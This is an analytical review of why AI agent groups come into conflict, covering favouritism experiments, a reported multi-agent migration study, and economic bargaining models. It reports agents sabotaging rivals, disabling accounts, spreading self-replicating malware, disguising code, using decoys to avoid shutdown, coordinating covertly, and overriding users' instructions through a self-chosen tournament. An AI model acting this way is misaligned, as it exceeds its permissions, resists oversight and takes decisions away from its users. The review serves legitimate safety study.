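Wang and colleagues then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, and the favouritism disappeared. Average choices stayed between 6.7 and 7.1 whichever groups the two pupils came from. The researchers suggest that models absorb group bias from human writing but also learn a norm of treating people fairly, which they apply only when they believe they are dealing with people. Chen's account explains the bias against other agents, since the agents lost nothing by their choice and had only a label to go on. But both conditions still held when the label was "human", so the account does not explain why the bias vanished.

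Labels can also influence whom an agent believes. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave twelve open-weight models questions with one correct answer, together with the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. Without groups, the models adopted the mistake 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when the researchers put the model and its peers in "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when they put the peers in "Group Green" instead. The models had no history with any of these peers, so the labels alone caused the difference. Humans were again an exception, as the models followed a mistaken human majority about as often as an unlabelled one.

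Correction from outside the group could backfire. Averaged over three kinds of group, the models followed their own group's mistake 16.7% of the time when nobody dissented and 21.4% when one outsider gave the right answer. A speed agent that correctly points out a flaw in the reliability group's tests might therefore make reliability agents more likely to repeat it. Most of these effects disappeared when Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step. The rates were then 8.0% for a Blue majority, 4.8% for a Green one and 6.7% without groups, so agents that reason before acting should be much less vulnerable.

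### Strangers and aliases

The history effect extends to agents that have no history. Chen introduced two new agents, one from each group, with a log entry stating that neither had interacted with anyone yet. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect towards them was 3.49 points, almost as large as towards agents with a history, so the model had applied what it learned about the groups to new members.

Favouritism persisted when Chen hid the group labels, but the agents could still recognise individuals by handles such as A7 and look them up in the log. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the same candidates new handles, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. With the labels visible, the new handles made little difference. The agents needed either a familiar handle or a group label to connect a candidate to what they had read. If the software company removed team names from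 its scheduler but kept each agent's ID, its agents could go on favouring their team-mates.

### Histories written by the experimenter

In live societies, the agents produce the history themselves, so it is hard to tell what they are responding to. Chen therefore wrote histories for them, hid the labels and let them keep points. Four of the scripts were:

- **Polarised:** each group favours its own members.
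- **Even-handed:** everyone splits points 5–5.
- **Reversed:** the agent's own group favours the other group.
- **Generous outsider:** the groups are polarised, but the in-group candidate always gave this agent 0–2 points out of ten, and the out-group candidate always gave it 8–10.

Positive numbers in the table mean that the model favoured the in-group candidate:

| Model | Polarised | Even-handed | Reversed | Generous outsider |
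|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All eighteen models favoured the other group after the reversed history. This counts against the view that scarcity alone divides agents, because every script gave them the same ten points to allocate. It also counts against the suggestion that models merely act out what they have read about psychology experiments, in which people favour their own side.

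Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. But an agent that only repaid generosity would behave in much the same way, because team-mates have been good to it in a polarised history, while in a reversed one they have given more to outsiders than to their own group. The two explanations predict different behaviour in the generous-outsider script. There, the eleven stronger OpenAI models sided with the outsider who had been good to them, and only the four smallest sided with the group. Chen describes this as individual reputation overriding conformity, but for the stronger models, repayment may be the more basic rule.

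Repayment cannot explain all of the favouritism. Chen also showed agents a polarised history containing only their own past gifts, and thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still favoured their group, by 4.5 to 8.2 points. With no record of gifts to repay, these models seem to have been continuing their own habit. The favouritism towards strangers is also hard to explain as repayment, although an agent might expect a generous team's newest member to be generous.

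GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship when Chen ran the tests, split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in live societies. After a polarised script, however, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Chen's explanation is that Astra began every live game with an even split, so it saw only even splits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. A company that tested either model only with copies of the same model could conclude that it never favours its own group, then see it do so after it joins a team where favouritism is already established.

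Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards the other group but barely copied favouritism towards its own. A capable model therefore does not necessarily copy the favouritism it observes, although Chen did not test the most capable Claude model.

### How favouritism starts

Copying can explain how favouritism spreads, but some agent has to show it first. In Chen's live societies, the label probably prompts that first favouritism. Agents in the first round have nothing to copy, so even a small label effect adds some favouritism to the log, which others can then follow. In most of the later experiments, Chen made giving free during the ten opening rounds, which is when labels have the most influence. Astra, Sonnet and Opus had no label effect when giving was free, and all three showed almost no favouritism until Chen wrote a history for them. The label may therefore matter more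 than its two-point effect suggests.

Favouritism could also start by chance. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* reports that models assigning tasks to artificial groups formed biases about them even though the groups did not differ. The models explored too little, so a few early results shaped their view of a whole group. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models, and rewarding exploration was the most reliable way to reduce it.

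Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, show mathematically how agents could split without any labels. Each of their simulated agents holds yes-or-no opinions and keeps an estimate of how far it distrusts every other agent. When it hears another agent's opinion, let *a* be the probability that the opinion is right, judged by the listener's own views, and *d* the probability that the speaker is misleading. The listener then expects to hear that opinion with probability

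Z = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d.

If *a* is 0.9 and the listener trusts the speaker (*d* = 0.1), Z is 0.82 and the message is unsurprising. If the listener distrusts the speaker (*d* = 0.9), Z is 0.18 and the message is surprising. After each message, the listener adjusts both its opinion and its distrust to make the message less surprising, with the larger change going to whichever it is less sure of. Agreement therefore builds trust, and agents move away from the opinions of those they distrust.

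A population of 100 such agents with random initial opinions can settle into two camps unrelated to their labels. Caticha and colleagues then made some agents treat messages from agents with their own label as more agreeable than they were. Whether the camps matched the labels depended on how strong this bias was and how many agents had it. They also checked the rule against a real language model, whose trust in a speaker changed in the predicted direction in 86% of 712 measurements. The simulated agents only exchange opinions, so the model explains how camps might form but not how they would divide GPU-hours.

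### Offers to change group

If agents favour a group only because of how it has behaved, they might leave it for one with better conditions. Chen tested this with three groups of four agents. Each agent started with 100–110 points in the richest group, 50–60 in the middle one and 0–10 in the poorest. After ten rounds, every agent could change group for free and keep its points.

Eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never accepted the invitation, and six more accepted it at most 10% of the time. Agents in the poorest group mostly explained their refusals by saying that their team-mates had returned their support. Weaker models were more likely to accept an invitation from the richest other group. GPT-4o accepted 93% of the time, but six of the stronger models accepted at most 3%.

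Chen then gave every agent scripted futures in which it had stayed or moved. When choosing between two strangers, agents that had moved favoured the one from their new group on 14 of the 15 models. On most of the stronger models, though, members of the new group gave about nine points to an established member and one to the newcomer. If the software company moved an agent from the speed group to the reliability group, the agent might quickly start favouring reliability agents but get little help from them.

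Wealth also affected favouritism. GPT-4.1 agents in the poorest group favoured their own group by 5.5 points, compared with 1.2 in the richest. This suggests that resources can influence how partial an agent is even when history is the main cause, though poverty is not the same as competition.

### Betrayal and repair

Chen also tested what happens when an agent's own group turns on it. Chen followed ten normal rounds with five scripted ones in which two named team-mates persecuted the agent and the rest of the group went along with it. The agent rated how strongly it identified with each group on a scale of 1 to 7. The in-group score minus the out-group score fell by 3 to 9 points on every OpenAI model. On most models, agents also stopped giving to team-mates who had not persecuted them. They kept eight or nine of their ten points rather than giving them to the other group.

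In the next round, either nothing happened, the persecutors apologised, they returned the points they had taken, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. On 14 of the 15 models, the victim favoured its group most after the reprimand. Fifteen rounds after the persecution, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points if nothing had been done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. On the strong models, the victim still gave the persecutors themselves almost nothing.

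The success of the reprimand fits Chen's account, because a reprimand is evidence of what the group as a whole will tolerate. An agent that only watched a team-mate being persecuted also identified less with the group, though the drop was about half as large as the victim's.

Chen also wrongly predicted that agents would become more generous to the group's other members after a tournament winner shared the prize with the group. The sharing had almost no effect. Chen suggests that agents learn a norm from repeated behaviour and treat a single act as information about one individual. This explanation is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

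Chen came closest to testing conflict between groups with a script in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. The script had no consistent effect on favouritism. GPT-4o favoured its own group by 2.4 points more, while GPT-5.1 favoured it by 2.0 points less. When Chen added a neutral third team that agents could join by giving up three points, every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra agent left its group to do so, including agents on models whose stated choice had been to stay.

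Chen's agents could not take or destroy each other's points, so the worst they could do to a rival was give it nothing. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about favouritism but very little about attack. If an agent in the software company copies its team-mates' habit of sharing GPU-hours only with each other, it might also copy a habit of cancelling the other group's bookings, but Chen did not test that.

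## The case that incompatible instructions are mistaken for hostility

Two agents that can undo each other's work can start fighting without any favouritism if their instructions cannot both be carried out and neither knows what the other was told to do.

Suppose a settings file in the software company controls how long the release's tests run. A reliability agent has orders to run the full six hours of tests, and a speed agent has orders to keep testing under one hour. The reliability agent sets the file to six hours. The speed agent sees that this breaks its instructions and changes it to one. Every time the reliability agent changes the setting back, it finds it changed again. It reasons that a bug would probably not be so regular, concludes that somebody is undoing its work on purpose, and locks the file. The lock really is meant to stop the speed agent, which responds by cancelling the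 reliability agent's access.

The reliability agent was wrong at first to suspect hostility, because the speed agent was only following orders and did not know whose setting it was changing. But each agent's defence looked like an attack to the other, and by the end the suspicion was correct. A false belief in hostility can lead to real hostility in this way. The two agents would still have this conflict even if the company bought more GPU-hours and deleted the team names.

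### Three migrations of one backend

The main evidence comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It describes an experiment with three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine held an application's backend (the part that runs on a server), written in Python. The researchers told each agent to migrate this backend to a different programming language, which TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* lists as Go, Rust and TypeScript. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed.

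Anthropic did 120 runs per model and observed each for four hours. *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, lists six models, which makes 720 runs in all: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers say behaviour they had seen in real use inspired the design, but they don't describe a case.

The runs consistently turned into what Anthropic calls a turf war. Agents on every model quickly assumed that someone was impeding their work on purpose, and they began to sabotage the others while protecting their own changes. With administrator rights, they disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that kept finding and shutting down rival processes. Some spread malware that copied itself, and the attacks grew more aggressive over time.

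Some agents also used disguise. The reasoning logs of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 show agents planning to make their programs look harmless or like a rival's. Disguise makes the original misunderstanding harder to correct. An agent that finds hidden code has good reason to think it is under attack, and with three agents involved, it may blame the wrong one.

### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

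- **Force:** one agent ends the conflict by taking away the others' access.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refuse to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Not settled:** the conflict is still going on when the run ends.

The models differed greatly:

| Model | How the conflicts ended | Time to settlement |
|---|---|---|
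| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Dozens of runs never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Truces in some runs, with written apologies | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Often a lockout first, which some agents later reversed to make a truce | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, some of them after a lockout | Mostly within two hours |

Anthropic does not single out Sonnet 5 in its discussion of the results. The only exact share it gives in the text is 98% for Mythos 5, or about 118 of 120 runs.

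In the runs that ended well, agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologized in text files or in the notes that accompany code changes, removed their malware, explained the clash and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a background program). Anthropic attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their recurring failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

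The fighting stopped when the agents read each other correctly, as the misunderstanding view predicts. But this is only a correlation. A model that is more careful in general might understand its rivals better and also be less willing to attack them, without the first causing the second.

Passivity rewards the wrong agent, even though it looks peaceful. If two agents withdraw because they decide the fight has gone too far, a third agent that keeps fighting gets the backend.

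### Lockouts that the winner reversed

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then gave the others their access back, and the three agreed to a truce. These runs appear as truces in Anthropic's chart, so the 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 includes some runs in which an agent used force.

These runs are some of the best evidence for the misunderstanding view. An agent that has locked out its rivals has little to fear from them and no need to bargain, so if it were hostile, or wanted only to finish its own migration, it would keep control. Giving control back makes more sense if the agent has realised that the others were also following someone's instructions. But it may instead have come to expect that its own user would disapprove of the lockout. Anthropic does not report how often either reason appeared in the logs.

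The lockouts also count against the idea that more capable models are simply more peaceful. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often succeeded in locking out the others before they resolved anything, and concluded that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner. Even a ten-minute lockout may do harm if a rival was halfway through changing a live system.

### Whether the truces were a success

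In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They agreed to compare the application's performance in each language and give the backend to the winner. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase and abandoned their users' instructions.

The Rust agent had proposed the contest because it expected to win. In its reasoning, it called the plan "self-serving but genuinely principled" and warned against seeming to pick measures that suited Rust. The other two agents accepted the measures as neutral.

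*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the truce worked between the agents but failed two of the three users. This is true, but any outcome would have failed at least two users, because one backend could not be migrated to three languages. A lockout would also have failed two, and an endless fight would have failed all three.

The better objection is that the agents decided which users' instructions to override. They chose the language based on performance, but a user might have asked for Go because the company's engineers know it, or for TypeScript because the rest of the application uses it, and a benchmark doesn't measure either of those things. The agents did not ask the users, who might have chosen Rust too.

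A truce in which the agents stop and ask for a person avoids this problem. Anthropic's truce category includes both kinds, so the 98% figure measures how often Mythos 5 agents ended their conflict by agreement, not how often the users kept the decision. A stricter test would count a run as a success only if the agents stopped the damage, kept each other's work and asked the people who gave the instructions to choose. A tournament could pass this test if the agents presented its result as a recommendation. The users would then have three working versions to compare and some data on how fast each runs.

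### Whether misunderstanding caused the fighting

The experiment shows that agents with incompatible instructions fight and often misread each other, but it is less clear that the misreading causes the fighting. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the other two agents' access. It noted that this would be very aggressive and "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless war that would leave the live system unusable. The agent had not mistaken its rivals for saboteurs, since it thought they might be colleagues, but it still considered locking them out.

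Anthropic found something similar outside this experiment, when it tested Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicates that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Better information about who the other agents are would not necessarily stop an agent that already represents its own actions as transgressive.

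The security experts TechRadar interviewed also disagree about the role of misunderstanding. Jeremiah Fowler thinks two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. Seemant Sehgal says conflict is the foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act on them, which would mean that two agents might fight even if they understood each other perfectly.

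Anthropic's own explanation falls between the two. Agents keep working until they finish or meet an obstacle, and newer models are better at getting past obstacles alone. They may also take an instruction too literally. Someone who asks an agent to buy shoes also cares about the size and the price, and someone who asks for a migration to Rust presumably doesn't want the agent to attack a colleague's work to complete it. An agent that misses this may treat another agent as an obstacle without forming a view on whether it is hostile. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, worries that more aggressive training will make agents overeager in this way, so that increasingly subtle mistakes in their instructions lead to conflict.

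Agents can also misread interference without suspecting an enemy. A post on Hacker News quotes a passage from the Mythos 5 system card about a test in which the software that ran the agents was slightly broken. Many independent copies of the model shut down agents they shared resources with, and used decoys and disguised names to try to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was stopping them because of particular words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary. Like the agents in the turf war, who blamed saboteurs, they acted on a guess about the cause before checking it.

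Anthropic could test whether misunderstanding caused the attacks by repeating the experiment but telling the agents at the start that two others have legitimate instructions to use different languages. If the attacks nearly disappeared, misunderstanding would be the main cause. If they continued at the same rate, the cause would be the incompatible instructions, or the agents' willingness to do almost anything to carry them out. Most likely, the attacks would happen less often but not disappear, and the agents would still not agree on a language unless they asked someone.

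### What was scarce, and whose values clashed

The scarce resource in the turf war was control of the live backend. An agent could write a Rust version without taking anything from the Go agent, and three versions could exist side by side, but only one could replace the original. The software company's groups can at least split 100 GPU-hours evenly, whereas migrating half the backend to Rust and half to Go would leave both users with something they didn't want.

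More of the usual resources, such as faster machines or an eight-hour limit, would not have helped, because they would have given the agents more opportunities to fight. A second live backend might have helped, but only if the users were willing to run two.

The local values were the three target languages, which came entirely from the users. The agents were copies of one model, so the Rust agent would presumably have fought for Go if the researchers had swapped the instructions. This makes the conflict unusually easy to end, at least in principle, because a person would only have to change two prompts. The software company could likewise settle the dispute over its settings file by choosing a length for the tests. The whole rivalry would be harder to settle, because the company wants both reliability and speed and would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other every time they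 clash.

The experiment is also weak evidence about damage to a shared goal, since the researchers gave the agents no common task. The three users presumably all wanted a working backend, and the Mythos Preview agent expressed concern about whether it would work. But Anthropic measured how the conflicts ended, not how much useful work they destroyed.

### Sides with only one member

The turf war experiment is strong evidence for attack, the fourth link of the chain. Each side was a single agent with no team-mates to favour, so the experiment provides no evidence for in-group favouritism.

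The three Claudes attacked each other, which counts against the kinship argument's suggestion that copies of the same model will be allies. But Anthropic does not report telling them that they ran on the same model, so the result shows only that being copies was not enough to make them allies. Agents that knew they were copies might behave differently.

Copies of one model have cooperated in other settings, sometimes against their developers' wishes. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents called themselves a "swarm", and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created.

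The agents' goals probably explain why these cases differ from the turf war. The OpenAI agents all wanted the answers to their cybersecurity tests. An agent could share an answer without losing it, and each gained from helping the others. Anthropic's agents also colluded readily in a pricing game, where they could all profit from high prices. The agents in the turf war could not all succeed, so they could not gain in the same way by cooperating. Training may also matter, since OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others.

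If shared instructions create allies, the five reliability agents among the software company's ten may cooperate closely because they have the same orders, even if nobody has given their group a name. An observer would see two loyal teams, but the loyalty might vanish as soon as the company gave one member different orders.

### Groups compete harder than individuals

A result about single agents might not hold for groups, and among people it often doesn't. Psychologists have repeatedly found that groups compete with each other much more than individuals do, which they call the discontinuity effect. The effect appears in laboratory games and outside them, such as in sport.

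Several causes may combine. People tend to expect a group to be more aggressive and less trustworthy than an individual, so they fear it more. Members encourage each other to seek more for the group and may feel a duty to do so even at outsiders' expense. Each member is also harder to identify and can leave others to object.

Some of these causes may also apply to AI agents. A reliability agent has more reason to suspect a plan when it finds five agents undoing its group's work than when it finds one. If the speed agents notice that the two groups' instructions clash, each may assume that another has already asked a person about it. The agents may also fail to restrain each other, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. If one agent thinks a lockout is reasonable,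 its four team-mates may well agree.

Larger groups could also make peace more likely, since any of the five agents might notice that the other side is following orders. But the agent that notices must persuade its team-mates. Anthropic tested this kind of persuasion by asking groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Over 400 discussions per model, groups on most models chose correctly only 17–36% of the time. Mythos 5 groups managed about 85%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A speed agent that understands the reliability group's position could easily fail to convince the other four. An explanation from the reliability group might make things worse, because Soffer and colleagues found that models were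 more likely to repeat their own group's mistake after an outsider corrected it.

To find out whether the turf war extends to groups, researchers would need to run it with several agents per side and make at least four comparisons:

| Question | Comparison | Result that would point to group conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups fight harder? | Two sides of five against two single agents | More force, or later settlements, with sides of five |
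| Is this more than crowding? | Sides whose members can talk to each other against ten agents with the same two instructions and no contact | More attacks when members can talk |
| Does loyalty depend on instructions? | Give one member of each side the other side's instruction | Agents protect the team-mate who disagrees and attack the outsider who agrees |
| Does hostility last? | Have a person choose one language, then give both sides a new task with no conflict in it | Agents still withhold help from the other side or attack it |

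The second comparison matters because ten agents make more changes than two and will get in each other's way more often, even if none of them becomes more aggressive. The last comparison is the most useful for a company because it shows whether consistent instructions are enough to end the conflict. If the agents keep fighting after someone resolves the contradiction, the company will also have to deal with what the two sides have learned to expect from each other.

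## The case that fighting is a failure of bargaining

Fighting uses up part of what the software company's groups are fighting over, so both would gain by agreeing at the start to the split that fighting would produce. Even a stronger group could do better by accepting a split in its favour than by fighting for one. Scarcity, loyalty or clashing instructions can explain why the groups disagree, but not why they pass up a deal that both would prefer. On the bargaining view, something must stop them from finding the deal or from trusting each other to keep it.

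### How much effort a contest wastes

Economists have a simple model of how much two sensible groups would waste without a deal. Each group has R agent-hours, of which group 1 spends F1 on fighting and group 2 spends F2. Fighting means anything that changes who gets what without adding to the work. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict in a similarly broad way, as interactions in which the parties use costly inputs against each other, so lobbying and lawsuits count as well as war.

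The hours that remain go into the release, so joint output is 2R − F1 − F2. Each group wants as much of that work as possible to serve its own local value, and its share depends on how hard it fights compared with its rival. Group 1 therefore gets

V1 = [F1/(F1 + F2)] × (2R − F1 − F2).

An extra hour of fighting raises group 1's share by F2/(F1 + F2)². It also removes an hour of output, and group 1 would have received its share of that hour. Group 1 does best where the gain equals the loss:

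[F2/(F1 + F2)²] × (2R − F1 − F2) = F1/(F1 + F2).

Group 2 has the same condition with F1 and F2 swapped, and both conditions can hold only if F1 = F2. If we call this shared amount F, the condition becomes (2R − 2F)/(4F) = 1/2, so F = R/2.

With 100 agent-hours each, both groups spend 50 on fighting, and the company loses 100 of its 200 hours. Neither group gains by cutting back alone. If one drops to 40 hours while the other stays at 50, it gets the benefit of 48.9 hours of work instead of 50. An informal understanding to fight less would also be unstable. If both groups spent only 10 hours on fighting, each would get the benefit of 90 hours of work, but a group that secretly raised its fighting to 35 hours would get about 121 and leave its rival with 34.

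In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) trace this model to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who presented an early form of it in 1988. Skaperdas published a more general version in 1992. The econometrician Trygve Haavelmo had modelled the choice between producing and grabbing as early as 1954, but other economists took little notice.

Groups have less reason to lobby a scheduler when lobbying barely affects its decisions. The model uses a number m to measure how decisive effort is, and changes group 1's share to F1^m/(F1^m + F2^m). When the groups fight equally hard, an extra hour raises a group's share by m/(4F) instead of 1/(4F). The condition becomes m(2R − 2F)/(4F) = 1/2, so F = mR/(m + 1).

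| m | Share for a group that fights twice as hard as its rival | Hours each group spends fighting | Hours lost out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 33 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 54% | 20 | 40 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Economists usually assume that m is at most 1, because above that level there may be no stable pair of choices.

A scheduler that favours one side does not prevent the loss. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a version of the contest in which one party has a built-in advantage. If the scheduler counts each hour of the reliability group's lobbying as four, with m = 1, the reliability group spends 33 hours and the speed group spends 67 to make up for its disadvantage. The reliability group gets two-thirds of the output, but the company still loses 100 hours.

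The more productive group can also end up with less. Suppose the reliability agents get four times as much done per hour as the speed agents. They lose four times as much work for each hour they spend fighting, so they fight less. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equations, the speed group then spends 83 hours fighting, while the reliability group spends 42, and the speed group takes two-thirds of what the two groups produce.

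### When the groups share part of the benefit

The software groups are not pure rivals, since both want the release. The following step is an illustration that extends the standard model. Suppose a fraction s of the output benefits both groups equally, whoever wins, and they compete only for the rest. Each group then receives s/2 of the output, plus its contest share of the other 1 − s. Fighting changes only the contested part, so an extra hour gains a group 1 − s times as much as before, while the cost of the hour stays the same. The condition becomes m(1 − s)(2R − 2F)/(4F) = 1/2, and therefore

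F = kR/(1 + k), where k = m(1 − s).

At m = 1 and s = 0.5, k is 0.5 and each group spends a third of its hours on fighting instead of half. Sharing half the benefit therefore reduces the waste by only a third. If the groups share 90% of the benefit, they still lose about 18 of their 200 hours to fighting.

This version assumes that the groups divide the shared part between them. With a working release, both groups might enjoy all of it, because one group's satisfaction doesn't reduce the other's. In that case k = m(1 − s)/(1 + s), and the loss at s = 0.5 falls to a quarter. So a shared goal reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it as long as the groups still have something to fight over.

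The exact figures deserve little weight because Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no study that had measured how effort turns into victory in real conflicts. The model also treats each group as a single decision-maker, which ignores the possibility that the five agents in a real group may each leave the lobbying to the others.

### Settling without disarming

A deal does not recover the hours that the groups have already spent preparing to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas study this with a two-stage game in which the parties first choose how much to arm, then either agree on how to divide the resource or fight. Arming strengthens a party's bargaining position, so it can be worthwhile even if nobody expects a battle.

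Suppose an open fight between the two software groups would destroy half of the remaining output, and m = 1. The way they divide the output makes a large difference:

| Outcome | Hours each group spends preparing | Hours of work each group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open fight | 50 | 25 on average |
| Deal that follows each side's odds of winning | 50 | 50 |
| Deal that splits the savings equally | 33 | 67 |
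| Even split with no preparation | 0 | 100 |

A deal that divides the output by each group's odds of winning saves what a fight would destroy, but it leaves the groups with just as much reason to prepare for one. Under the other deal, each group gets what it would expect from a fight plus half of what they save by not fighting. Strength is worth less under this deal because part of the division doesn't depend on it. The mathematics is the same as in the illustration above, with s as the fraction that a fight would destroy.

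Both groups would prefer the last row. But if one is unprepared, the other can take nearly everything, which again raises the question of why they can't promise not to prepare.

### Why groups miss deals that both would prefer

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation for wars between states in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that both sides would prefer to a costly and risky fight.

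For example, suppose the two software groups could fight for control of all 100 GPU-hours. The reliability group would have a 60% chance of winning, and each group would use up the equivalent of 10 GPU-hours in the fight. The reliability group can therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 hours from fighting, and the speed group 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the reliability group between 50 and 70 hours is better for both groups than fighting. This is the bargaining range, and its width of 20 hours equals the total the two groups would use up in the fight.

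Private information is one reason groups might miss this range. Suppose the speed group doesn't know whether the reliability group has found an administrator key that would raise its chance of winning to 90%. With the key, the reliability group could expect 80 hours from a fight, and the speed group could expect nothing. The speed group can offer 80 hours, which its rival will accept with or without the key, and keep 20. Or it can offer 50 and keep 50 if its rival doesn't have the key, but face a fight if its rival does.

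The low offer is worth more on average to the speed group whenever it thinks the chance that the reliability group has no key is above 40%. At 70%, the low offer is worth an average of 35 hours and has a 30% chance of leading to a fight. The reliability group could announce that it has the key, but a group without one would say the same to get the better offer. It could prove this by showing the key, but then the speed group might get the key revoked.

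Another reason is that the groups may be unable to commit to a deal. If the company plans to double the speed group next month, the speed group can promise to respect a 50–50 split, but nothing forces it to keep that promise once it is larger. The reliability group may do better by locking it out now. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives the same example with two countries, one of which attacks because the other will soon be more powerful. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human capabilities.)

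Groups can have this problem even if neither is growing. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, two equally strong parties meet twice, and a party that loses a fight at the first meeting is gone by the second, so the winner no longer needs to arm. If m = 1 and the second meeting counts as much as the first, both parties prefer to fight whenever fighting destroys less than 20% of the resources. If the second meeting counts half as much, the threshold drops to about 14%. Caring more about the future makes them more willing to fight, although people often expect long relationships to encourage cooperation.

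In that model, the parties know each other's strength and aims, but they fight because they cannot make binding promises about next year's weapons. Similarly, an agent that locks its rivals out of a shared machine may have concluded that it would otherwise have to guard its changes for as long as they had access.

Fearon's third reason is that some prizes cannot be divided. The live backend in Anthropic's migration experiment was one such prize because it could not run in three languages. Fearon put less weight on this reason and wrote that "essentially just two mechanisms" resolve the puzzle. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains that most disputes involve several issues on which the parties can trade, and that they can draw lots for a prize they can't split. Some of the coding agents did something similar when they settled their dispute with a tournament.

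Clifton points out that once lots are drawn, the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to do so. The parties' inability to commit can therefore lead to fighting over an indivisible prize, just as it can when a rival is growing.

The range also shrinks if the groups dislike each other's success. In the GPU example, if each group counts every hour its rival gets as a loss of half an hour to itself, the range narrows from 50–70 hours to about 57–63. If each counts it as the loss of a full hour, the only acceptable deal is exactly 60–40, and the slightest disagreement about the odds will rule it out. Favouritism could therefore contribute to fighting indirectly, by leaving less room for mistakes in the negotiations. Clifton expects such spite to appear where developers select agents for beating their opponents, as the software company would if it rewarded whichever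 group finished ahead.

### Attackers and defenders

In many disputes, one side wants to change something and the other wants to keep it. For example, the speed group may want to shorten the tests while the reliability group guards the settings file. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues studied such disputes in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*. They divided 276 experiment participants into attacking and defending groups of three.

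Each person received 20 experimental euros per round and chose how much to put into their group's fighting fund. Money in the funds was always lost. If the attackers' fund was larger, they took everything the defenders had left. Otherwise, people on both sides kept what they hadn't spent.

In the basic version of the game, attackers contributed about 7.7 euros each and defenders about 10.6, which used up 46% of their combined money. The attackers won 22.5% of the rounds. Game theory predicts that attackers would contribute slightly more than defenders and win 32%.

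De Dreu and colleagues tried two ways of making the attackers more effective. Letting group members fine each other raised the attackers' contributions but not their success. Letting members contribute one after another, so that each could see what the others had done, raised the attackers' success from 20% to 35%. The attackers' main weakness therefore seems to have been poor coordination, which made them waste money on attacks that were too small. AI agents can read each other's plans in seconds and might not have this weakness, so the failure rate of human attackers could be a poor guide to theirs.

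Defenders have to spend even when no attack comes, because they must decide before they know whether one will. *Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) analyses the game with one person on each side. If both play as well as possible, the attacker stays peaceful about 37% of the time, and spending nothing is the defender's least likely choice.

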